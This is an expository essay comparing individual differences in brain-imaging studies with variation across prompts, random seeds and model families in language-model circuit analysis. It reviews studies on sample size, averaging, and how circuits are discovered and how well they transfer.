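Connectivity was more reliable in the datasets that scanned each person for longer. Its reliability was 0.39 in the UK Biobank (6 minutes per person), 0.48 in the study of children (20 minutes), and 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project (60 minutes). The three datasets also differed in participants' ages and in scanners, so scanning time does not explain the whole difference.

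Longer scans would strengthen the correlations, but not enough to detect them reliably in small samples. At a reliability of 0.48, an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to about 0.087 with a perfectly reliable brain measure. Marek and colleagues calculate that detecting a correlation of 0.06 takes about 2,200 people, without correcting for multiple tests. Detecting a correlation of 0.087 would still take about 1,000.

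Longer scans can still save money, because recruiting people also costs money. For small correlations, the number of people needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the reliability. Suppose a study would need 1,000 people if its brain measurements were perfectly reliable. In the earlier example, one scan per person gives a reliability of 0.2, so the study needs 5,000 people and 5,000 scans. Four scans per person give a reliability of 0.5, so it needs 2,000 people and 8,000 scans.

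If scans are the only expense, scanning each person once is cheaper. But if recruiting and testing each person costs as much as four scans, the one-scan design costs as much as 25,000 scans and the other design as much as 16,000. This is one reason to combine large samples with longer scans.

Marek and colleagues found that about 25 people are enough to map the typical organisation of a group, and they note that repeated scanning can map a single person precisely. Their conclusion that studies need thousands of people applies to correlations between traits and ordinary differences between brains, not to all imaging studies.

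#### Are a few hundred people sometimes enough?

In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) agreed that brain-wide association studies (BWAS) need thousands of people when they test brain features one at a time, but argued that models combining many features can work with fewer. They tested such models on six measures from the Human Connectome Project, age and five related to cognition, and got replicable predictions for five of them with between 75 and 500 people.

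Spisak and colleagues also objected to how Marek and colleagues had estimated the exaggeration in small studies. Marek and colleagues had measured how well a model fitted the same people they had used to build it, which always makes the fit look too good. Spisak and colleagues instead used cross-validation, in which the researcher builds the model on some of the people, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different divisions. Their estimates were no longer too high on average, although they still varied widely in small samples.

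In their reply, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) applied the same method and code to the larger and more diverse study of children. Of the 64 combinations of brain measures and traits they analysed, 31% replicated when they built the models on 1,000 people, 14% with 500 people and none with 75. They concluded that Spisak and colleagues had chosen some of the strongest relationships in an unusually uniform dataset.

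The two datasets also differed in scanning time. Predictions of cognitive ability were about 40% less accurate in the children than in the Human Connectome Project. As a rough guide, a drop in reliability from 0.79 to 0.48 would weaken a simple correlation by about 22%, so less reliable brain measurements may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The exchange shows that a few hundred people can be enough when the relationship is strong and the measurements are good, but not for most combinations of brain features and traits. Even these replication rates may be too high, because both teams drew their samples repeatedly from the same datasets. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues warn that this overestimates how well results will hold in new populations. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) examines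 how such analyses can be biased.

### Separating people, tasks and days

So far, W has combined every reason why two scans of one person differ. Some of these differences are noise, but others may be real, because a person's brain networks could change with the task or from day to day. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) separated these influences using scans of nine of the ten members of the Midnight Scan Club, leaving out one because of head movement.

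Each of the ten sessions included rest and four tasks. The researchers calculated the correlations between 333 brain regions separately for each person and each of the five conditions. Because short scans give unreliable networks, they pooled the sessions into two sets of five. They then compared every network with every other and sorted the pairs by what they had in common:

| What the two networks share | Average similarity | Increase |
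|---|---|---|
| Neither person, task nor session | 0.56 | – |
| Task only | 0.60 | 0.04 above different people |
| Person only | 1.08 | 0.52 above different people |
| Person and session | 1.13 | 0.05 above the same person |
| Person and task | 1.34 | 0.26 above the same person |

The values can exceed 1 because they are correlations after a standard transformation, Fisher's z. Converted back, 0.56 is a correlation of about 0.51, 1.08 is about 0.79 and 1.34 is about 0.87. The increases compare average similarities, so they are not percentages of variance.

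Features shared by everyone and features particular to each person had effects of about the same size. A group-average map therefore captures real features that people share, but it omits each person's stable individual pattern, which is roughly as important. Differences between sessions had little effect. Pooling five sessions averages out some day-to-day variation, but the balance of effects was similar when the researchers analysed all ten sessions separately.

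Individual differences were strongest in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, while regions for movement and the senses were more alike across people. But when Laumann and colleagues compared scans of Poldrack from different sessions, they found the largest changes in visual and movement regions. A map of where scans differ can therefore depend on whether the scans come from one person or several.

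#### What crossing the factors made possible

Gratton and colleagues could separate these effects because their data were crossed, meaning that every person did every task in every session. If Anna had only rested and Ben had only done a memory task, nobody could tell whether their networks differed because of the person or the task. If each person had done only one task per day, the effects of task and day would have been impossible to separate too.

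Crossing people with tasks also showed that tasks changed people's networks noticeably, but mostly in a different way in each person. Networks from two different people were only 0.04 more alike when they came from the same task than when they came from different tasks, while two networks from the same person were 0.26 more alike. Averaging over people would keep the small change they share and cancel much of the rest, making tasks seem to affect brain networks less than they really do.

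## What corresponds to an individual in a language model

The argument against group-average brain maps depends on stable differences between people. Before applying this argument to language models, researchers have to decide what counts as an individual. If each prompt is like a person, a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts is a group average, with the same problems. If each prompt is like one trial from a single person, the circuit describes one individual, the model, and the other individuals are other models.

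The second view fits better. The table pairs the parts of a brain-imaging study with their nearest counterparts:

| Brain imaging | Language model | What they share | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Model trained from one seed | Common design, separate development | Seeds learn from the same data, while people have different lives |
| Session | Checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | One individual at another time | Training changes the weights between checkpoints |
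| Task | Task | A set of stimuli that call for one kind of answer | People get instructions, while models may get only the prompts |
| Trial | Prompt | One stimulus and one response | Repeating a prompt gives the same activations |
| No counterpart | Model family | – | Families differ in construction |

### Prompts as trials

Two prompts to the same language model pass through the same weights, so they don't differ in the way two people's brains do. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) compares giving a model 40 prompts in one session to having one participant read 40 sentences. Both produce 40 observations of one individual. Analysing them as 40 independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication.

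The formula for the variance of a group mean, B/N + W/(N × n), shows how much this error matters. Here B is the variance between models trained from different seeds, W is the variance between prompts, N is the number of models and n is the number of prompts per model. If B = 1 and W = 4, giving one model 1,000 prompts instead of 10 reduces the variance only from 1.4 to 1.004, while dividing 1,000 prompts equally among ten models reduces it to 0.104. These figures apply to claims about all models trained in the same way. For a claim about only the one model tested, only the second term matters, and the extra prompts reduce it from 0.4 to 0.004.

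A prompt also differs from a trial with a person, whose brain responds differently each time they see the same picture. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, points out that a model with fixed weights has no such variability, so all variation between trials has to come from the stimuli. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently because software picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities, but the probabilities after a given text stay the same. In van Rooyen's example, each text gives clues about an unnamed concept, and the results generalise to new concepts, not to new models.

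A prompt is therefore like a trial with a new stimulus. According to Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, the usual fMRI analyses ignore differences between stimuli, so their conclusions technically apply only to the faces or words in the study. Van Rooyen cites simulations of studies that sampled both participants and stimuli. Tests that allowed only for variation between participants rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 60% of cases.

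The closest warning about averaging over prompts comes from recordings of single neurons. Neurons fire irregularly, so researchers usually average their activity over many trials. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* explains that averaging suppresses signals that vary independently from trial to trial. Researchers think these signals explain why a person's or animal's choices and response times vary in difficult decisions.

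### Seeds as people

Two models trained from different seeds are the nearest thing to two people. They can perform equally well and still differ inside.

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks' accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. The researchers measured which of 1,000 test images each network represented as similar. In the last layer they analysed, the similarity patterns of two networks shared, on average, only 44% of their variance. The researchers recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and studying groups of them.

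Language models also vary between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Most runs of the same size had similar accuracy, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Checkpoints are a looser match for sessions. A person's brain changes little between two scans a week apart, while a model can change greatly between two checkpoints early in training. Mehrer and colleagues trained their networks for 350 passes through the data, and from about the 50th pass each network's representations were fairly stable and remained distinct from the other networks'. Only late checkpoints therefore resemble repeated scans of one adult, since early ones are more like scans of a growing child.

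Tasks match most directly between brain studies and language model studies, because researchers can give people and models the same sentences. But researchers gave the name "indirect object identification" to a set of prompts, and a model may not process them all the same way.

Comparing model families is more like comparing species than comparing people. Healthy adults share the same major brain structures, while model families can differ in their number of layers, how they split text into tokens, and their training data. Any of these differences could explain a difference in mechanism between families.

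### The transfer argument

The lesson from brain mapping carries over to prompts, seeds or families only if four premises hold for them:

1. Mechanisms vary between the units.
2. The averaging procedure assumes that the mechanisms match.
3. The variation is larger than the error from measurement and analysis.
4. The question is about single units.

Each premise needs different evidence for each kind of unit:

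| Premise | Prompts | Seeds | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Variation | Circuits from two kinds of prompt fail each other's transfer tests | Models from one recipe do the same task in different ways | Equally able models from two families do the same task in different ways |
| 2. Assumed match | The method averages each edge's score over all prompts | The method averages over components matched by position or role | The method averages over components matched by relative depth or role |
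| 3. More than error | Two kinds of prompt differ more than two samples of one kind | Two seeds differ more than repeated analyses of one model | Two families differ more than seeds within a family |
| 4. Single units | Why did the model give this answer? | How does this released model work? | How does this family work? |

#### Do mechanisms vary?

Rai and colleagues found pairs of prompt variants for the same task where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. They found such pairs for indirect object identification in all three models they tested.

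The evidence for seeds is more ambiguous. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes seeds of Pythia-14M, a very small model, that learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words along similar paths. The layer containing the key attention heads varied between seeds, but a mechanism can be in a different layer and still work the same way, just as a language region can lie further forward in one person than in another.

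*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares model families by switching off attention heads. On indirect object identification, the most important heads in GPT-2 small and OLMoE 1B-7B were name movers, which copy the remaining name. In Pythia 1B they were heads that attend to the previous token, and in OLMo 1B they were heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all preferred the correct name nearly 100% of the time. The comparison used only one model for each architecture and size, so the differences could come from the random seeds rather than the families.

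#### Does averaging assume a match?

Within one model, an edge is the same edge for every prompt, so averaging over prompts can't blur locations the way averaging over people does. But it can still combine different mechanisms. Suppose half of the prompts depend only on edge A and the other half only on edge B, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Both edges then average 0.5, and the resulting circuit contains both, although no prompt uses both.

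Researchers can't simply average head by head across models trained from different seeds. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 2 in one model need not correspond to head 2 in another. More often, researchers study one released model and assume that others resemble it. They then risk mistaking one individual's peculiarities for a general rule, which is the reverse of the risk with group brain maps.

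#### Is the variation more than error?

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their extractions and found that circuits can differ even when the model and the type of prompt stay the same. Researchers need to know how large this difference is before they compare units. For example, a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 between circuits from two kinds of prompt is little evidence of a difference between the kinds if repeated circuits from the same kind overlap by 0.5, but it shows a substantial difference if they overlap by 0.9.

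Overlap between circuits can also be a weak guide to whether they work on each other's prompts. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, keeping the top 5% of edges in each circuit. The median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 when both did. The failed transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence of different mechanisms than the overlap scores.

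#### Is the question about single units?

Researchers can average over prompts to learn which components usually matter for a task, even if some prompts depart from the average. But to explain why a model gave one harmful answer, they need the mechanism behind that answer.

### Exact readings and altered parts

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists several advantages of studying these networks rather than brains. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli without measurement noise, and later study the same neurons, unchanged. They can also read the strength of every connection from the weights, while neuroscientists still struggle to map which neurons connect.

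Recording noise is one of the main reasons for averaging brain maps, and language models don't have it. A single prompt gives a repeatable attribution score, so a researcher can analyse it alone. This makes the third premise easier to test, because a difference between two prompts' scores can't come from recording noise, though it can still come from the choice of corrupted prompt or the approximation used to calculate the score.

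Researchers can also alter any part of a model, down to a single neuron or weight. An fMRI scan shows where the brain responds but not whether the response is necessary. In animals, neuroscientists can use light to silence neurons or make them fire. To test the first premise, researchers can take a circuit found on one kind of prompt, run it on another kind, and check whether it still produces the behaviour.

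Different laboratories can also study exactly the same network. In the essay's example, the author and colleagues all know unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector. Neuroscientists, by contrast, soon lose access to a particular neuron because they have to remove the probe, the volunteer leaves, or the neuron changes.

#### Copying is not retraining

Anyone with a model's weights can make an identical copy, so a thousand servers running the same weights are all running one individual. Retraining creates a new individual, possibly even with the same random seed.

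This happens because computers round numbers, which makes totals depend on the order of addition. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding 8 at once gives 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 such training runs of a graph neural network produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although the final errors were similar. Running a trained model also introduced some variation, so activations repeat exactly only if the software fixes the order of calculation.

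Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much accuracy varied between training runs of image-recognition networks. The standard deviation was 0.027 with different seeds and 0.02 with fixed seeds, so the processors alone produced about 55% as much variance as the processors and seeds together. These networks are not language models, but the results show that a seed number doesn't always identify an individual the way its saved weights do.

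Outside researchers often don't have the weights of commercial models. Lin warns that companies update such models without notice and cites large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. Someone who repeats an experiment on a model with the same name may therefore be testing a different individual.

### Describing one model or generalising to others

A complete account of one language model could be useful even if nothing in it generalised to other seeds or families, because many people can use the same model. Suppose a billion people use a model, and a researcher finds the mechanism that makes it give dangerous medical advice. If engineers remove that mechanism, every user benefits. A complete account of one patient's brain, by contrast, helps mainly that patient.

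The thought experiment removes the need to generalise across models, but the account would still have to cover the prompts that those people write. A circuit found on a few hundred medical questions may not explain the model's answers to other medical questions.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes a single case, and nomothetic research, which seeks general claims. A list of the heads in a GPT-2 circuit may be enough for idiographic research. For nomothetic research, the researcher has to say which other models should have the circuit, and why.

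In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 new versions of BERT, an older Google language model, from different seeds. On most tests, the original BERT scored within the new versions' range, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a text. Small differences in data and training may explain part of these gaps. Even so, the most widely studied version of a model may not be typical of what its training procedure produces.

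#### What would a representative sample be?

To generalise, researchers need a sample that represents some population. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, then asks what a representative sample of such instances would be. Researchers cannot draw language models at random the way a pollster can draw names from a country's adults, because no one has a list of all possible models, and developers built the existing ones for particular research or commercial purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that most work in the field has covered only three broad kinds of network: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models.

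Psychology has a similar problem, since its studies have long included too many English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. But psychologists can at least say which people are missing. For language models, researchers would first have to decide whether the population includes only existing models or also those that someone could build, and how much weight to give each kind.

Testing more models helps but doesn't solve this problem. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) revisits a finding from a single model, text-davinci-002, which is no longer available. The researchers tested 41 models with downloadable weights and compared the human result with the full range of model results. That range describes only the models tested, which are not a random sample of all language models. When a study includes very few independent models, Lin recommends limiting its conclusions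 to those models.

Models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds form a much clearer population, because researchers can draw new members at random. Sellam and colleagues offer the Multi-Bootstrap for this case. It repeatedly draws random sets of the available seeds and test questions, with replacement, and recalculates the average result each time. The spread of these averages measures how much the result could change with other seeds and questions.

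Small samples still limit such claims. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of their ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. If the ten are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs is about 3% to 56%. More runs would narrow the interval, but each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips, and today's largest models cost far more to train.

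#### Objections to the search for general claims

The thought experiment supports an objection that Trott considers, that interpretability is idiographic (it studies individual models) and need not generalise. He accepts that generalisation would not matter in that case, but argues that many researchers do look for universal circuits. He quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that without universal features the field would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If a developer replaces a model after a year, even a complete account of it soon stops being useful unless some of it applies to the successor.

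Automated tools might solve this by finding the circuits in each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models resemble one another and to organise the results. This is a good reason to want a theory, but if the tools were reliable and efficient, engineers could examine each new model without predicting its circuits from the old one.

Another objection is that two circuits are the same if they do the same job, whatever else differs. Trott agrees that they must at least share a function, but thinks other similarities, such as when they form during training, can strengthen the case that they are the same. His own test was on simple attention heads in Pythia models. He answers critics who find it too narrow by arguing that generalisation should at least work in an easy case.

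The last, practical objection is that most developers release neither extra seeds nor checkpoints. Trott concedes this but argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to answer, and recommends starting with open models such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Studies of these can show how much small models vary across seeds, but Van der Wal and colleagues' runs only go up to 410 million parameters, and much larger models may vary differently.

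## Averaging over prompts within one model

Standard circuit discovery ranks edges only by their average attribution scores over a dataset, so it returns a single circuit even if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

Averaging over prompts can hide a rare mechanism. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts depend on edge A and the other 10 depend on edge B, and each edge scores 1 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Edge C scores 0.2 on every prompt. The averages are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, so a researcher who keeps two edges keeps A and C. If this circuit preserves the behaviour fully on the first 90 prompts and not at all on the other 10, its average faithfulness is about 0.9. The researcher would probably accept the circuit, since the usual target is 0.8. Scores can also cancel out. An edge that raises the correct answer's logit on half of the prompts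 and lowers it equally on the other half has an average score of 0.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset mixes prompts that rely on two different mechanisms. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addition problems, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity-binding prompts, which list several objects and their boxes and then ask what one box contains. They found one circuit from 600 addition problems, another from 600 entity-binding prompts, and a third from a mix of 300 of each, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

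| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit failed on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit failed on addition, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit matched the addition circuit on addition and beat the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way.

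The edges of the mixed circuit suggest that it combines parts of the two separate circuits instead. Of these edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. If the model had used a third mechanism for both tasks, more of the edges should have been new. Llama has roughly a million edges, so the top 5% contains about 50,000, which is enough to include parts of two mechanisms.

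Rai and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks, two other models and two other scoring methods. The mixed circuit therefore resembles the apparent shared region in the strip of cortex. Both results accurately summarize a dataset, but it is misleading to read them as descriptions of a single prompt or person.

### Variants of one task

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition and entity binding by accident, but prompts for a single task can also differ. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the complexity, for example by adding a third person to the Mary and John sentences. Others changed the syntax or replaced names with letters. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it transferred to variants that differed in only one respect. They counted a transfer as failed only if faithfulness dropped by more than the choice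 of test prompts could explain.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may only partly overlap.

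Some differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues used entity-binding prompts with eight objects and varied which object the question was about. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and last positions, and circuits transferred less well between positions that were further apart. This looks more like one mechanism whose parts change step by step than a switch between two mechanisms.

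Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of these pairs share a variant, so the totals do not show how often circuits transfer in general. The circuits for continuing a sequence transferred every time, so changing the prompts does not always change the mechanism.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

If averaging combines mechanisms, researchers can try to separate the prompts first. Rai and colleagues propose three steps:

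1. **Describe each prompt.** Score every edge on the prompt and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
2. **Group similar prompts.** Compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers, then use a clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar numbers together.
3. **Find a circuit for each group.** Average the scores within each group and continue as usual.

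In one test, the researchers mixed Mary and John sentences with repeated sequences and gave them to GPT-2 small. The algorithm sorted the prompts into seven groups without task labels, and each group contained prompts from only one task. The sequence circuits had a faithfulness near zero on almost all the Mary and John sentences, and vice versa. When the researchers grouped the prompts at random for comparison, every circuit worked on both tasks.

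The method was less successful within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of prompts were placed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants for only four of the seven pairs, and circuits from random groups did so for two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution did not consistently do better than random grouping.

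For these tests within a task, the researchers also told the algorithm how many variants to look for, which someone studying a new dataset would not know. The groups also depend on approximate attribution scores. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis about a mechanism and test it by measuring faithfulness on held-out prompts. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

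### Counting components across prompts

Another option is to find a circuit for each prompt and count how often each component appears. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks and five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. In their main analysis, the circuit Cᵢ for prompt i contained the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They then defined the task's consensus circuit as

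S_P = {c : (number of prompts i with c in Cᵢ) / n ≥ P}

where n is the number of prompts. With P = 50%, for example, the consensus circuit contains every component that appears on at least half of the prompts.

An overlap map of prompts uses the same calculation as an overlap map of people, with prompts in place of people and components in place of voxels. Poor alignment can explain low overlap between people's brains, but not between prompts, which need no alignment.

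To see how well the consensus describes individual prompts, Li and Subramani calculated "reuse", the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus, averaged over prompts:

reuse = average of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

With P at 50%, the median reuse was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. That is still far above chance. If each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, a neuron would appear in the circuits for about 100 of the 1,000 prompts, and almost none would appear in as many as 500.

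Whether prompts seem to share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail. Similarly, children's brain connectivity matched the group average well between large networks but poorly between individual regions.

High reuse at P = 50% could occur even if prompts used different mechanisms. If half of the prompts used one set of components and the other half used a separate set, the consensus would contain both sets and reuse would still be 100%. Results at stricter thresholds rule this out. Mean reuse for heads and MLP blocks was 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%, so a substantial core appeared on every prompt.

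#### The same core for different tasks

We can learn little about any particular task from that core. Li and Subramani switched off each task's consensus circuit and measured how much accuracy fell, then switched off the circuits of the other five tasks instead. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. The coarse circuits, though consistent across prompts, were therefore not specific to a task. The neuron circuits were not consistent across prompts. They were mostly specific to their task, but removing the one for indirect object identification, for example, did not reduce accuracy on that task at all.

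In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general work that almost any prompt requires. A map of brain activity during reading would similarly include visual areas that respond to any text, which is why neuroscientists subtract the response to nonwords. Corrupted prompts should serve the same purpose, but the results suggest they remove only some of the components that do general work.

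Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The figures also depend on the scoring method. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that the main method, EAP-IG, found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

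Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should redefine a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs. A simple version would give the share of prompts on which each component appears in the circuit, as the atlas of the language network shows the share of people with a language response at each location.

### Families of prompts

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in the differences between prompts. They wrote 3,000 versions of the Mary and John sentences, using 15 different wordings. The recipient's name came first in half of them ("Mary and John") and the giver's in the other half ("John and Mary").

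Their method traces a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answers correctly. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer and looks for what makes each attention head among them attend to a particular word. A head's attention depends on a comparison between vectors at two positions. The researchers split this comparison into separate directions and measure how much each earlier component contributes along each one. They call these contributions signals. They remove the strongest signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then trace the heads that produced those signals in the same way. The method needs no corrupted prompt.

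The circuits formed families, but the families differed between models:

- **GPT-2 small** had two clear families, one for each order of the names. The wording made little difference.
- **Pythia-160M**, a model of similar size, had many small families that followed the wording rather than the order of the names.
- **Gemma-2 2B** had no clean division by either.

The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues support the same conclusion for GPT-2 small. They tested seven pairs of variants of this task, including the two name orders, and no pair transferred in both directions.

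The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the signals as well as the components. This helps explain how circuits can reuse most of their components, as Li and Subramani found, and still work differently. For example, one name mover head in GPT-2 small took part in both families but received very different signals in each. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked the recipient's name as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to this mark. When the recipient came first, the name mover could not use this mark and relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive rather than conclusive.

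Circuits also differed across translations. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (r = 0.83), but this correlation is based on only six pairs of languages.

To summarise a family, the researchers choose a "representative circuit", which is the prompt's circuit that is, on average, closest to the others in the family. Unlike an average, it is guaranteed to belong to at least one prompt, but it can also include details peculiar to that prompt.

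### Networks from many texts and from one

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. The method separates a mixture of signals into sources that are as statistically independent as possible, and neuroscientists use it to find networks in fMRI data, either from one person or from many people's scans joined together. Liu and colleagues treated the outputs of a model's MLP blocks as the brain signal and texts as the people. They extracted ten networks from many texts joined together, then extracted networks from single texts and counted how many of those matched a group network, defined as a Jaccard overlap above 0.2.

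The texts were news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and computer code. Matches across all four types total 2,716 in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Five of the ten group networks in ChatGLM3-6B matched nothing in any single text.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their processing among more networks, so extracting ten from a short text is too coarse. The group networks may also be poor descriptions of how these models process any one text. Or a short text, like a short scan, may give an unreliable map. Researchers could check this last possibility by extracting networks from each half of a long text. If the networks from the two halves matched each other but not the group networks, the problem would be the group networks.

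### Graphs of a single prompt

Researchers can avoid averaging over prompts altogether by explaining one answer at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic does this with "attribution graphs":

1. **Replace the neurons.** The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with features that are mostly inactive and often match recognisable concepts.
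2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They fix the attention patterns at the values the model used on that prompt and add correction terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. **Draw the graph.** Each edge is the activation of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the next.
4. **Prune it.** They keep the parts with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

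*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features in the model itself, and it answered "Sacramento". This result is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt.

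The graph does not show how often the model works this way. Averaging over prompts can suggest a mechanism that no single prompt uses, but readers of a single graph may mistake one prompt's mechanism for a general rule. In another case, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before Claude began a line of a poem, which suggests that it planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or the tool may have missed some plans.

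Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. They call these cases "existence proofs", meaning they show a mechanism operating in a particular context. Wider studies are needed to show how common the mechanism is. *What's the plan?* (2026) is one such study of planning. It examines rhymed poetry and question answering in several models, and reports planning in models with as few as one billion parameters.

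#### Comparing one graph with another

Comparing graphs can make mechanisms look less general than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided what might be one concept into several narrower features. Two graphs with different features may therefore describe the same mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of sharing they observe as a lower bound.

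A small study, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, measured how many features carried over between prompts with the same structure but different names or places. About 64% did. The share was highest in early layers, at 80% to 92%.

To describe mechanisms that hold across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues had to bring averaging back. The transcoder has fixed connections between its features, but many link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The researchers therefore weighted each connection by how the features behave over a large set of texts:

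average weight = V × mean(aᵢaⱼ) / mean(aⱼ)

Here V is the fixed connection from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations. The result was easier to interpret, but it depended heavily on which features tended to be active together.

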